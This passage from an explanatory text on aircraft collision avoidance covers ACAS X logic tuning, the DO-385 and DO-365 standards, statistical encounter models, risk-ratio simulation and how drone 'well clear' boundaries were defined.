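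Online costs also enforce coordination. ACAS X has to work alongside TCAS for many years, so it keeps TCAS's leader-follower messages. When the leader sends "do not climb", the follower adds a large cost to every climbing advisory and picks the best remaining advisory.

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tested a table computed for both aircraft together, which in theory should do better than one computed for a single aircraft. Each aircraft looked up the best pair of manoeuvres and flew its own half, with no messages between them. With perfect sensors, this method had fewer NMACs than TCAS and far fewer alerts. With realistic sensor errors, it had about twelve times as many NMACs as TCAS. In one encounter, each aircraft's system estimated that its own aircraft was the higher of the two and advised a descent. Under the same errors, the single-aircraft table combined with TCAS-style messages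 had half as many NMACs as TCAS.

### Several intruders

A second intruder would add at least two more variables to the state and make the table at least a hundred times larger. ACAS X instead looks up the costs for each intruder separately and combines them. The obvious method is to add them, but one simulated encounter shows the problem. The ownship had one threatening intruder and another that was moving away:

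| | Descend | Climb | No advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost for intruder 1 | 0.00595 | 0.00741 | 0.00601 |
| Cost for intruder 2 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.00695 | 0.00841 | 0.00601 |
| Higher of the two | 0.00595 | 0.00741 | 0.00601 |

Adding the costs for the two intruders favours no advisory, because the sum counts the cost of the alert twice although the pilot would hear it once. ACAS X instead takes the highest cost over all intruders for each action, then picks the action whose highest cost is lowest. Here that was a descent, which took the aircraft safely between the two intruders. TCAS advised a climb over both, too late to avoid a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

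One setting of this logic was about twice as safe as TCAS across 500,000 simulated encounters with two intruders and realistic sensor errors. But passing between two aircraft would have been dangerous if the second had been closer. Katz and colleagues also describe a case in which intruders are equally far to the left and right, so turning either way looks equally bad and the system advises no manoeuvre.

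### Tuning the weights

The 2011 weights were a starting point. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, describe how Lincoln Laboratory revised them over fifteen months and nine versions of the logic. The team measured each version in three ways:

- Safety was the risk ratio, with separate figures for NMACs that the system induced and those it failed to prevent.
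- Operational suitability covered how often the system alerted in safe, routine traffic, and how far its advisories pushed aircraft from their intended paths.
- Pilot acceptability covered reversals, advisories to cross the intruder's altitude, and confusing sequences of advisories.

The team computed the risk ratio from millions of encounters generated by a statistical model. For the other measures, it replayed more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had alerted around busy US airports. More than 80% of TCAS alerts in these areas occurred during normal operations, and about half occurred when aircraft under visual rules passed others with a planned 500 feet of vertical separation.

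All nine versions were substantially safer than TCAS, but pilots would not have accepted the first. It produced nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the encounter. The team raised the cost of a reversal and made the cost of any further reversal infinite, which is in effect a rule against it, since no expected benefit can outweigh an infinite cost.

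Early versions also gave fewer alerts than TCAS but more of the disruptive climb and descend advisories. The original cost was the same for telling a pilot to level off as for telling a pilot to climb steeply. The engineers added a cost that grew with the difference between the aircraft's vertical speed and the advised one, and milder advisories replaced many of the climbs and descents.

By the ninth version the risk ratio was 0.0148, compared with 0.036 for TCAS. Induced NMACs had fallen by half, disruptive advisories by 28% and reversals by about two-thirds. Holland and colleagues report a 59% cut in the overall alert rate in their summary but 50% in the text. TCAS always alerts when two level aircraft meet head-on with 500 feet of vertical separation, but the tuned logic does not.

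The team's stated aim was to equal or beat TCAS on every measure. The ninth version fell short on one because it strengthened its advisories 6% more often than TCAS did. It tended to start with the mildest advisory that might work and strengthen it if needed, while TCAS often started with a strong one and weakened it later. Fewer strong first advisories and fewer strengthenings are both desirable, but here reducing the first increased the second.

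The engineers adjusted the weights until the measurements were good and the advisories looked sensible in the hundreds of encounters they examined one by one. The tuned weights therefore do not record anyone's judgement of how many needless alerts would be as bad as one collision. Much of the specification came instead from the measures, the choice of test encounters and the experts' opinions of individual cases. Katz and colleagues say the final balance had to suit the FAA, its European counterparts, equipment makers and pilots' associations, and they mention formal methods for working out such groups' preferences.

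### A standard that contains the answer

RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2018), known as DO-385, turned this work into a standard for ACAS Xa and ACAS Xo. It is 1,366 pages long. The first volume sets performance requirements and bench tests, and the second gives the algorithms in Julia code. Manufacturers load the published table and write the software that looks up values in it. They can later update the logic by loading a new table.

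By prescribing the table, the committee also fixed the balance between safety and alerts, so a manufacturer cannot raise the cost assigned to an alert to give its customers a quieter system. A table leaves manufacturers less code to get wrong than the TCAS rules did. But a poorly chosen cost or a gap in the encounter model would affect every aircraft with the equipment, and each unit would still pass its tests.

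DO-385 allows manufacturers to depart from many of its requirements if they can show equivalent performance, but they must meet every provision that lets the equipment work with other aircraft's systems. The standard also explicitly exempts ACAS Xa and Xo from having to detect non-cooperative aircraft.

### The low-altitude limits reopened

ACAS Xa kept TCAS's limits on advisories near the ground, so it gives no resolution advisories below 900 feet on approach or 1,100 feet on departure. Each limit works like an infinite cost on any advisory below that height. According to Katz and colleagues, trials of TCAS with airline crews led its designers to raise the limit.

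In January 2025 a regional airliner and a US Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River near Washington's Reagan National Airport. Katz and colleagues report that TCAS worked as designed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, wrote to the FAA in February 2026 about safety problems it had found, including the design of the helicopter routes and heavy reliance on pilots to keep aircraft apart by eye. The accident led RTCA's collision avoidance committee to reconsider the altitude limits.

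For that review, NASA researchers asked pilots about lowering the limits to 500 feet on approach and 400 feet on departure. *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop* (Rorie and Sadler, 2026) reports on five online sessions in which 12 airline and business-jet pilots discussed 11 scenarios. In one pair of scenarios, an aircraft descended through 1,500 feet on approach with traffic 1,000 feet below it. The crew would hear only "traffic, traffic" under the current limits, but the proposed limits would add an instruction to climb after that alert.

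All 12 pilots wanted the limits changed, provided nuisance alerts did not rise sharply. Seven suggested 500 feet for approaches, but their suggestions for departures ranged from 200 to 900 feet. Several said they lacked the information to recommend a figure. They worried that needless advisories would distract crews during landing and reduce trust in the system. They also pointed out that, under the current design, an advisory disappears when the aircraft descends through the limit, and the crew may think the threat has passed.

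The sessions are weak evidence for any particular limit. Rorie and Sadler had presented them as a response to the Potomac accident, which made the pilots more alert to the benefits of low-altitude warnings. Every scenario involved a genuine threat, so the pilots never experienced nuisance alerts, even though their support depended on how common those would be. The sessions also used slides instead of running the actual ACAS Xa logic. Simulations could estimate how many more alerts each limit would produce and how many NMACs it would prevent, but someone would still have to decide how many extra alerts during landing are acceptable for each NMAC avoided.

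According to a House Armed Services Committee summary, the ALERT Act, a bill responding to the accident, would have the FAA evaluate changes to the limits, considering human factors, training, controllers' procedures and the risk of overlapping alerts. The NTSB objected that studying whether lower limits are feasible does not fully carry out its recommendations.

### The rotorcraft version

Katz and colleagues say the Potomac accident showed the need for ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters and new types of aircraft such as air taxis. Like the drone versions, it uses gentler climbs and descents than ACAS Xa and adds horizontal advisories. RTCA's committee page, *SC-147, Traffic Alert & Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)*, lists the airliner and drone versions as complete and ACAS Xr as current work.

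RTCA's *Program Management Committee Meeting Summary* (2025) records that in December 2025 another committee postponed the next edition of its DAA standard for larger drones to match a later timetable for ACAS Xr. At the same meeting, RTCA's president said that EUROCAE planned to close the European group working on ACAS Xr, and EUROCAE's representative replied that it had no such plan. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE publishes MOPS for airborne collision avoidance systems*, that group later issued a draft collision avoidance standard that covers crewed rotorcraft, with comments due by 4 May 2026.

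## 2008 to 2025: simulated encounters as the evidence for approval

The safety case for TCAS, and later for ACAS X, rests largely on simulated encounters. Test pilots cannot fly at each other thousands of times, so engineers use Monte Carlo simulation, generating millions of artificial encounters and running each one with and without the avoidance system. The encounters come from an *encounter model*, a statistical model fitted to recorded flights so that each kind of situation occurs about as often in the simulation as in real flight.

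MITRE, a US research organisation, built one of the first such models in the 1980s from only 1,683 encounters recorded at 12 radar sites. Its simulated aircraft manoeuvred only vertically. The model supported the US requirement to carry TCAS. Later models from ICAO and Eurocontrol added turns but allowed each aircraft only one turn and one change of vertical speed per encounter. *Airspace Encounter Models for Conventional and Unconventional Aircraft* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2009) used radar tracks to show that real aircraft often manoeuvred several times. Such intruders are harder to avoid because the tracking software lags behind each change of course.

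### From radar tracks to new encounters

*Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) describes a much larger model that Lincoln Laboratory built for the FAA. The team collected about 24 million flight hours of data from more than 120 US radars between December 2007 and August 2008. Software joined the radar returns into tracks and searched for pairs of aircraft that came close enough for TCAS to treat one as a threat.

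A coarse search found 5,156,995 candidates, and stricter tests of proximity and data quality cut these to 943,386. The team set aside encounters in which both aircraft were flying under visual rules without a controller's help, which left 599,794. It then removed 51,984 encounters in special-use airspace, where military exercises take place, 125,003 formation flights and 10,940 approaches to parallel runways. The model is based on the remaining 411,867 encounters.

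Because of these exclusions, a system could do well on this model and still alert needlessly on every parallel approach. The ACAS X team covered such routine traffic separately by replaying recorded encounters.

The team described each encounter with 16 variables, including the altitude layer, the class of airspace, each aircraft's speed, turn rate and vertical speed, and the distances at which the two aircraft passed. A table with a probability for every combination of values would need far more data than nine months of radar could supply. A *Bayesian network* needs less data because it records only which variables depend directly on which others.

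Airspace class, for example, depends on altitude layer. In the lowest layer, from 1,000 to 3,000 feet above the ground, 22,504 of the 197,960 encounters took place in Class B airspace, which surrounds the busiest airports. The model adds one to the count for each of the four airspace classes, so that no class has a probability of zero. When it generates an encounter in that layer, it picks Class B with probability 22,505 ÷ 197,964, or 11.4%. Software chose the links between variables by scoring candidate networks. The score favours links that explain the data and penalises those that add more probabilities than the data can support.

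Generating a new encounter takes three steps:

1. The software draws an altitude layer, then an airspace class, then the remaining variables, each from the table that matches the values already drawn.
2. A second network supplies each aircraft's turn rate and vertical speed second by second, usually from 40 seconds before the closest point of approach to 10 seconds after.
3. The software rotates and shifts the two paths so that, if neither aircraft takes avoiding action, they pass at the distance and angle drawn in the first step.

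The team checked the result by comparing recorded and generated encounters on features that the network did not explicitly include. The aircraft crossed in altitude in 12.46% of recorded encounters and in 11.42% of 10,000 generated ones. Slow-closing encounters, in which TCAS is less effective, made up 0.34% of the recorded set and 0.56% of the generated set. Kochenderfer and colleagues concluded that the model was realistic, but both gaps are about three times the sampling error, so the model probably produces slightly too few crossings and about 65% too many slow closures. The extra slow closures make the test harder for TCAS, which is safer than making it easier.

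The FAA soon put the model to use, in Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar's *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (2009).

### Traffic without a controller

In the 2008 model, at least one aircraft is in contact with a controller, who has probably already told a pilot about the conflict. The two aircraft's movements therefore depend on each other, so engineers call the model *correlated*. The drone and the crop duster have no controller. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Uncorrelated encounter model of the National Airspace System version 1.0* (2008) covers traffic under visual flight rules and names drones as a main reason for modelling it. An *uncorrelated* model assumes that two aircraft meet by chance, so the software can generate their paths separately and then combine them.

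US aircraft flying under visual flight rules normally set their transponders to code 1200 when no controller is handling them, so they are easy to pick out in radar data. Two weeks of recordings gave the team 74,000 flight hours. The team used the same tracks to represent powered aeroplanes without transponders, because radar alone does not give their altitude.

Gliders and balloons fly too differently for that substitution, and most carry no transponder. The team instead gathered more than 96,000 satellite-navigation tracks of these aircraft, many of which pilots had uploaded to hobby and competition websites. It used them to build nine models for types ranging from paragliders to weather balloons. The tracks show how such aircraft move but not how many are in the air, so the models cannot give a collision rate per flight hour. Pilots who enter competitions may also fly differently from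 those who don't.

Eurocontrol's current model, CREME, adapts the correlated US model to more than 12 million flight hours recorded over nine European countries between 2015 and 2018. It also removes the effect of TCAS advisories where an aircraft transmitted a record of one. The US team could not do this because its radar data did not show when a pilot was following an advisory, so some flight paths meant to be unassisted may include manoeuvres that TCAS prompted. The team expected little bias, partly because US pilots often did not respond to advisories.

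### Collisions prevented and collisions caused

Because each encounter runs twice, engineers can split the NMACs that occur with the system into two groups. An *unresolved* NMAC happens in both runs. An *induced* NMAC happens only in the run with the system. Dividing each group by the number of NMACs without the system gives

risk ratio = unresolved ratio + induced ratio

Suppose engineers simulate 100,000 encounters, and 10,000 end in an NMAC without the system but only 1,500 do with it, including 300 that were safe without it. The system prevented 8,800 NMACs and caused 300. The unresolved ratio is 1,200 ÷ 10,000 = 0.12, the induced ratio is 300 ÷ 10,000 = 0.03, and the risk ratio is 1,500 ÷ 10,000 = 0.15.

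The count of 1,500 has a sampling error of about √1,500, or 39, which is 2.6%. The risk ratio is therefore 0.15, give or take about 0.004. The induced count of 300 is less certain, with an error of 17, or nearly 6%. Running more simulations reduces these errors but does not correct a mistake in the encounter model.

A second system might also score 0.15, with an unresolved ratio of 0.05 and an induced ratio of 0.10. It would protect more of the aircraft already in danger but put more of the others at risk. Both systems would satisfy a requirement that sets only the total equally well.

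The induced part also depends on which encounters the engineers include. If every simulated pair starts on a collision course, no encounter is safe without the system, so the induced ratio must be zero. The Lincoln Laboratory model therefore also generates encounters in which the aircraft would pass safely.

Drone standards use the same calculation for other events. According to Riedel, they set separate ratios for losing well clear, for NMACs with intruders that have no avoidance system, and for NMACs with intruders that carry TCAS. These ratios don't measure absolute risk. To find the number of NMACs per flight hour, engineers multiply the probability of an NMAC in an encounter by the number of encounters per flight hour. A drone that meets other aircraft once in 100 hours has 100 times the risk of one that meets them once in 10,000 hours, even if both have a risk ratio of 0.15.

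### Searching for rare failures

In most generated encounters the aircraft pass far apart, so a direct simulation spends most of its time on cases that any system would handle correctly. With *importance sampling*, engineers draw dangerous encounters more often than the encounter model would and give each one less weight to compensate. If the model produces encounter x with probability p(x) and the engineers draw it with probability q(x), an NMAC in that encounter counts as p(x) ÷ q(x) instead of 1.

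If 1% of encounters are close and a tenth of those end in an NMAC, the true probability of an NMAC is 0.001. Drawing 100,000 encounters directly would yield about 100 NMACs, with a sampling error of 10%. If the engineers make half of the draws close ones, they get about 5,000 NMACs, each with a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02. The estimate is still 5,000 × 0.02 ÷ 100,000 = 0.001, but the sampling error falls to about 1.4%.

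The method's estimate can become erratic if a few NMACs occur in encounters where they weren't expected. The other encounters in this example carry a weight of 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98, so one induced NMAC among them adds as much to the estimate as 99 NMACs among the close ones. The *cross-entropy method* reduces this problem by running the simulation in rounds and shifting the draws each time towards the encounters that produced NMACs.

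Designers also look for individual failures, because even an accurate probability does not show what went wrong. They can vary vertical speeds, accelerations and miss distances by hand until the system fails, but they cannot think of every bad combination. *Adaptive stress testing* automates the search. It controls the chance events in the simulator, such as the intruder's manoeuvres and sensor errors, and uses reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) to find the most likely sequence that ends in failure.

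Suppose one NMAC requires five manoeuvres in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 10, and another requires one such manoeuvre and a sensor error with a probability of 1 in 100. If these events are independent, the first sequence has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the second has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The search should return the second, because designers gain more from fixing the more likely failure. Katz and colleagues say that collision avoidance was one of the technique's first applications, and that researchers have since used it on flight management systems, self-driving systems and large language models.

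Stress testing does not measure how common failures are, and a search that finds none does not prove that none exist. Only formal proof can rule out a failure, and the proof holds only under its stated assumptions.

### Sensors and pilots in the simulation

A risk ratio depends on every part of the simulated chain, including the sensors that detect the intruder and the pilot who responds. Lincoln Laboratory tested a proposed camera system for the Global Hawk drone that could see 110 degrees to either side of the nose and 15 degrees above and below the flight path. The horizontal view covered most intruders, because Global Hawk generally flies faster than aircraft flying under visual flight rules. But the camera was fixed to the drone, so its view tilted when the drone banked, and it missed many intruders during turns. A simpler sensor model, with the same chance of detection in every direction,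 would not have shown this problem with turns.

For crewed aircraft, simulations usually assume ICAO's standard pilot, who responds to a first advisory after 5 seconds and to later ones after 2.5 seconds. The recordings around Boston showed how often real pilots depart from such assumptions. Adding a fixed share of pilots who do not respond is an improvement, but it assumes the same share in every encounter. Londner and Moss argue in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* that such models can underestimate the risk in the encounters where pilots are least likely to respond. They used radar recordings of TCAS encounters to build a model in which the probability of a response depends on the situation.

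A remote pilot has more to do. ACAS Xu, the version for larger drones, gives vertical and horizontal advisories. Starting a few minutes before the closest point of approach, it also shows bands of headings and vertical speeds to avoid to remain well clear. The pilot has to choose a manoeuvre from this guidance, often after asking a controller, and keep adjusting as the bands change.

Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2024), in *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems*, tested how much assumptions about the pilot affect simulation results. They simulated 72 encounters at 8,000 feet between two drones that both had ACAS Xu and were on course to collide. The encounters combined two pairs of speeds, four angles and nine pairs of vertical speeds. The 15 pilot configurations differed in whether the pilots followed the guidance, the advisories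 or both, in which dimensions they manoeuvred, and whether they spent an extra 10 seconds consulting a controller. They ran each configuration once per encounter with perfect sensors and ten times with random sensor errors.

The table gives the share of runs in which the drones lost well clear, as the US standard for larger drones defines it:

| What both pilots followed | Usual total delay | Perfect sensors | Sensor errors |
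|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance, vertical and horizontal | 4.5 seconds | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| Guidance, vertical and horizontal | 14.5 seconds | 9.7% | 4.2% |
| Guidance, vertical only | 4.5 seconds | 12.5% | 4.6% |
| Guidance, horizontal only | 4.5 seconds | 16.7% | 13.8% |
| Guidance, horizontal only | 14.5 seconds | 27.8% | 21.4% |
| Advisories only, vertical and horizontal | 4.5 seconds | 75.0% | 69.4% |

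The avoidance logic was identical in every row. With perfect sensors, NMACs occurred only when pilots followed the guidance after the long delay and ignored the advisories. With sensor errors, they also occurred in some runs where pilots responded quickly to advisories but manoeuvred only horizontally.

A shorter delay reduced losses of well clear overall, but it made at least one encounter worse. One drone was climbing and the other descending as they converged at 45 degrees. With the long delay, they wove and eventually passed. With the short delay, they kept turning away and back until the simulation ended, five minutes after they should have met. Stroeve and colleagues call this *livelock*, a computer science term for processes that keep reacting to each other without finishing their work. It arises because the guidance does not coordinate the two drones and each simulated pilot returns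 to the planned course as soon as the bands allow, which recreates the conflict. Random sensor errors broke the cycle in seven of ten runs.

These percentages do not predict how often real drones would lose well clear, because the 72 encounters were a chosen set and the simulated pilots ignored right-of-way rules and had no controller directing them. Real pilots might notice that they were going round in circles. *Including intent in detect-and-avoid systems for remotely piloted aircraft systems* (Stroeve and Kroon, 2025) reports that earlier trials of ACAS Xu with human pilots produced no livelock. But some pilots in those trials returned to course too soon, and they followed fewer than half of the horizontal advisories from the fourth update onward.

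Stroeve and Kroon ran a smaller test of eight level encounters with horizontal guidance only. Drones using ACAS Xu lost well clear in 12.5% of runs with fixed delays and perfect sensors, and in 24.65% of runs with sensor errors, random delays or both. In the 2024 study, sensor errors mostly reduced losses of well clear, so engineers cannot assume that a simulation without them will overstate or understate the risk. Livelock also appeared when only one of the two aircraft manoeuvred.

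In the same paper, Stroeve and Kroon tested an alternative that plans routes for both aircraft together. It always kept the aircraft well clear of each other and added about 0.9 kilometres of flying per encounter, compared with 8.5 for ACAS Xu. But it relied on the aircraft sharing their positions and planned routes instantly, which a crop duster with no transmitter cannot do. Stroeve and Kroon were also testing their own design, on a very small set of encounters.

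The 2024 pilot model has 26 adjustable settings, or 40 when all its random elements are active. Stroeve and colleagues recommend that validation reports state the values used, so that readers can compare systems fairly. A pass mark for a DAA system also needs to specify these values, because a manufacturer could otherwise meet it by assuming a better pilot.

### What flight tests add

Flight tests check whether the simulation behaves like real equipment. During the development of ACAS Xa, the team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major tests. According to Katz and colleagues, the team used these tests to correct its simulation tools, gather pilots' opinions of the alerts and find faults in the system's performance.

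The tests could not have confirmed the risk ratio, because the aircraft had to stay safely apart at all times and the team chose the encounter geometries instead of drawing them at random. Even if 279 randomly drawn encounters had all ended safely, the true failure rate could still have been as high as about 1 in 90 at 95% confidence. The ninth tuned version of the logic had a simulated risk ratio of 0.0148, or about 1 in 68, so a test of that size could barely have distinguished it from a perfect system.

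Once the system was more mature, testing moved from scripted flights to airline-type operations. ACAS Xa flew across the United States for nine months in ordinary traffic. The evaluation was meant to find out whether the alerts were acceptable in daily use, and it led to changes in the traffic advisories and tracking software. The aircraft would have encountered few real collision threats, if any.

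### From the committee to an approved unit

RTCA published DO-385, the standard for ACAS Xa, in 2018, after the RTCA and EUROCAE committees had accepted the simulation and flight results. The FAA adopted it in a Technical Standard Order, TSO-C219, which took effect on 28 February 2020. A manufacturer has to show only that its unit meets the order, not that the logic prevents collisions. To install the unit on a type of aircraft, an applicant must also meet the FAA's airworthiness guidance and obtain a type certificate or a supplement to one.

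The logic was slow to enter service after it was approved. In *Collision Avoidance Systems* (2023), a presentation to manufacturers, Maggard of the FAA reported that no one had yet applied for approval under TSO-C219. The FAA had stopped accepting applications for new TCAS II units in March 2022 and was reviewing a revised order, TSO-C219a, to match a European one. European rules did not yet allow ACAS Xa.

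The approval process also covers equipment that isn't working, a danger that encounter simulations usually leave out. In 2006 a business jet and a Boeing 737 collided head-on over Brazil. The jet's crew had not noticed that their transponder and TCAS were off, so neither aircraft received an advisory, and everyone on the Boeing died.

The FAA later strengthened its rules on such failures. It classifies a missing or incorrect ACAS Xa resolution advisory as "hazardous" and a false one as "major". Software that could cause a missing or incorrect advisory without warning the crew must meet Level B, the second-strictest level of the aviation software standard. Maggard noted that some applicants still described an unannounced loss of TCAS as a minor failure or as having no effect on safety.

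The FAA accepts a higher probability of these failures than it normally would for hazardous ones, because pilots can look out the window and controllers keep aircraft separated. The drone over the farm has no pilot on board and no controller, so its designers could not claim the same allowance on those grounds.

### Averages and unfamiliar traffic

The main objection to this kind of evidence is that a good average can hide a type of encounter that the system makes more dangerous. Suppose 9,900 of the 10,000 NMACs without the system come from ordinary encounters, and the system cuts those to 990. The other 100 come from an unusual geometry, and the system doubles those to 200. The overall risk ratio is 1,190 ÷ 10,000, or 0.119, which is better than the 0.15 in the earlier example. Pilots who often fly the unusual geometry would be safer without the system.

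Developers can answer part of this objection by breaking the results down. The Lincoln Laboratory model lets them fix the altitude layer or airspace class, or make one aircraft follow a set path such as a departure route, and calculate a separate ratio for each case. Stress testing can find a bad geometry that no one thought to examine.

Both methods can find only what the model can generate. The 2008 correlated model has two aircraft and no map, so it has no approach paths or helicopter routes. It also excludes encounters below 1,000 feet above the ground, so it cannot show the effect of lowering the altitude limits on advisories, a change under review since the Potomac collision. Lincoln Laboratory has since built a separate model for aircraft landing and taking off.

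The objection is stronger for new kinds of traffic. Kochenderfer and colleagues warned in 2008 that their data included few uncrewed aircraft, if any. They expected the correlated model to suit drones that controllers handled exactly like crewed aircraft, but said it would need adjustment for others. Drones are also likely to turn and climb at different rates from crewed aircraft.

Developers have responded by building more models. In *Representative Small UAS Trajectories for Encounter Modeling*, Weinert, Edwards and colleagues describe flight models for small drones based on open-source data instead of radar tracks of past drone flights. Katz and colleagues list other models for hobby drones, air taxis and air ambulance helicopters, and say that developers must rely on expert knowledge where data are scarce. A risk ratio from such a model depends on a forecast of how the aircraft will fly,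 and simulating more encounters does not make that forecast more reliable.

Monitoring after approval can correct some of these errors. TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a message each time they issue a resolution advisory, and the FAA and Eurocontrol collect these messages to look for problems. But a system that never detects an intruder issues no advisory, so if the drone's sensors missed the crop duster, the monitoring would not record the near miss.

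## 2013 to 2022: "well clear" given numbers for large drones

TCAS and ACAS Xa back up pilots who are already watching for other aircraft. A drone has no pilot on board, so if it carried only a collision avoidance system, nothing would take over the pilot's earlier duty to remain well clear. According to Riedel, this was a particular concern with aircraft flying under visual flight rules, which controllers often do not separate from other traffic. *Ensuring Interoperability between UAS Detect-and-Avoid and Manned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (Thipphavong, Cone and Lee, 2017) cites an estimate that drones without DAA could fail to remain well clear of such aircraft about once every 50 flight hours.

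An FAA-sponsored workshop defined "sense and avoid", the older name for DAA, as the capability to remain well clear of other traffic and avoid colliding with it. The NMAC already served as a test for collision avoidance, but there was no test for remaining well clear, and NASA researchers argued that any system for keeping drones apart from other aircraft needed one.

### Candidates and criteria

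A US expert panel coordinated work by NASA, Lincoln Laboratory and the Air Force Research Laboratory on a numerical definition of "well clear". NASA's contribution was *A Family of Well-Clear Boundary Models for the Integration of UAS*, in which Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues presented a set of candidate definitions based on the TCAS advisory logic. The candidates all combined distance thresholds with a time threshold, but they measured time in different ways. NASA's software still includes separate versions for modified tau, for the time to closest approach, and for the time until the intruder enters a protected area.

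Serres (2019), in *Low C-SWaP Detect and Avoid*, gives the two main criteria for choosing among the candidates:

- Safety: if two aircraft lost well clear and neither took avoiding action, the probability of an NMAC had to be below 5%.
- Suitability: a drone that remained well clear should rarely set off TCAS in the other aircraft.

The chosen definition achieved 2.2% on the first criterion. The second criterion strongly influenced the size of its boundary, because TCAS gives its advisories long before an NMAC. A larger boundary would have reduced both figures, but drones would have manoeuvred around more harmless traffic and needed longer-range sensors. RTCA's drone committee and the FAA commented on the panel's recommendation, and RTCA published the agreed definition in 2017 in its DAA standard, DO-365.

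### Time and distance combined

DO-365 is for drones heavier than 55 pounds that fly under instrument flight rules, between 400 feet above the ground and about 18,000 feet. The delivery drone over the farm is too small and too low for it. Away from airports, a drone and a cooperative intruder lose well clear when three conditions hold at once:

- modified tau is at most 35 seconds
- the projected horizontal miss distance is at most 4,000 feet
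- the present vertical separation is at most 450 feet

Modified tau is

τ_mod = (r² − D²) ÷ (r × closing speed)

where r is the horizontal range and D is 4,000 feet. It is zero whenever r is 4,000 feet or less, and infinite if the aircraft are farther apart than that and not closing. TCAS uses the straight-line distance between the aircraft instead of the horizontal range. The 35 seconds come from the TCAS setting for high altitudes, which DO-365 applies at every altitude.

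Suppose a drone and a light aeroplane are flying level at the same height, head-on, and closing at 300 feet per second. They lose well clear when

(r² − 4,000²) ÷ (300r) = 35, or r² − 10,500r − 16,000,000 = 0

The positive solution is about 11,850 feet, nearly two nautical miles. At that distance, the two aircraft are 39.5 seconds from meeting. If they were closing at only 20 feet per second, the boundary would be at about 4,370 feet. The boundary has no fixed shape because it depends on how the aircraft are moving as well as where they are.

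D has to equal the miss-distance threshold, which is 4,000 feet. Suppose D were only 3,000 feet and two aircraft were going to pass 3,500 feet apart. As they drew level, their closing speed would fall to zero and modified tau would become infinite, so they would count as well clear again at their closest point. When D is also 4,000 feet, any pair that is going to pass within 4,000 feet has a modified tau of zero by the time they are closest.

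A drone in level flight 500 feet below an airliner is well clear, because the vertical threshold is 450 feet, but it can still trigger a TCAS resolution advisory for the airliner's crew.

### Must alert, may alert, must not alert

DO-365 covers only remaining well clear and leaves collision avoidance to a separate system. It defines three alerts for the remote pilot. *Preventive* and *corrective* alerts are cautions, and a corrective alert should leave the pilot time to agree a manoeuvre with air traffic control. A *warning* alert means the pilot must manoeuvre immediately.

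For each alert, the standard divides the possible situations into three zones:

- In the *hazard zone*, the system must alert.
- In the *non-hazard zone*, where the aircraft will pass far enough apart, any alert is a nuisance alert and the standard prohibits it.
- In the *may-alert zone* between them, the designer decides.

It also sets the earliest, latest and average acceptable times for an alert. On average, corrective alerts must come at least 55 seconds before the intruder enters the hazard zone, and warnings at least 25 seconds before. A system can therefore alert later in some encounters if it alerts earlier in others.

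A system that always alerted would fail the test in the non-hazard zone, and one that never alerted, to avoid nuisance alerts, would fail in the hazard zone. The zone between them allows for sensor errors and different methods of prediction. Thipphavong and colleagues, for example, simulated a DAA system that added about 560 feet to the 4,000-foot thresholds and 15 seconds to the warning time. DO-385, by contrast, requires makers of ACAS Xa to load a prescribed table.

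Thipphavong and colleagues also worked on a rule for what the guidance may recommend near an aircraft with TCAS. Earlier simulations had shown that the drone's vertical manoeuvres could make an NMAC more likely if not coordinated with the other aircraft's advisory. RTCA therefore wanted a region in which the DAA system would offer no altitude guidance and no change of vertical speed greater than 500 feet per minute, unless the drone had received a coordination message. This region had to include every situation in which TCAS would issue an advisory.

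The draft definition left out some encounters in which TCAS can alert. It required the aircraft to be less than 50 seconds from reaching the same altitude *and* on course to pass within 800 feet vertically. Two aircraft flying level 500 feet apart vertically will never reach the same altitude, so the draft excluded them. Thipphavong and colleagues tested the draft and two alternatives on 1.3 million encounters, covering every combination of a set of speeds, angles and offsets to include rare cases. RTCA adopted a version that replaced "and" with "or" and used the current vertical separation instead of the predicted one.

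### A smaller boundary for aircraft that do not transmit

The alert times determine how far away the drone's sensors must detect other aircraft. In the head-on example, a corrective alert 55 seconds before the boundary comes when the aircraft are about 28,350 feet, or 4.7 nautical miles, apart. If the intruder has no transponder, the drone needs a radar with at least that range. According to Serres, the radar that met the original standard weighs more than 50 pounds, too much for many drones of a few hundred pounds.

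Aircraft without transponders do not carry TCAS, so one of the two reasons for the large boundary does not apply to them. Lincoln Laboratory and NASA compared four smaller boundaries with the original in a million simulated encounters. All five used 450 feet vertically:

| Boundary | Horizontal threshold (feet) | Modified tau (seconds) | NMAC risk ratio | Loss-of-well-clear ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
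| Candidate 1 | 2,000 | 15 | 0.021 | 0.10 |
| Candidate 2 | 2,200 | 0 | 0.021 | 0.09 |
| Candidate 3 | 1,500 | 15 | 0.028 | 0.12 |
| Candidate 4 | 2,500 | 25 | 0.016 | 0.12 |
| Original | 4,000 | 35 | 0.028 | 0.12 |

The differences in NMAC risk were not statistically significant. The figures in the last column are harder to compare because each measures success against a different boundary. The differences were clearer when the simulated radar had a range of only two nautical miles. The drone's performance then became much worse with candidate 4 and the original boundary but hardly changed with the other three. The head-on example shows why, since a radar with that range would detect the intruder about one second before it reached the original boundary.

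RTCA's committee chose candidate 2, a cylinder with no time component. In the head-on example, a drone now loses well clear at 2,200 feet from a non-cooperative aeroplane, about seven seconds before they meet, but at 11,850 feet if the same aeroplane has a transponder. The simulations covered drones flying at up to about 100 knots, and Serres cautions that the results may not apply to faster ones. The simulations also assumed perfect sensors, which is an important limitation because the new definition was meant to allow smaller and cheaper radars.

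### Two ways to meet the standard

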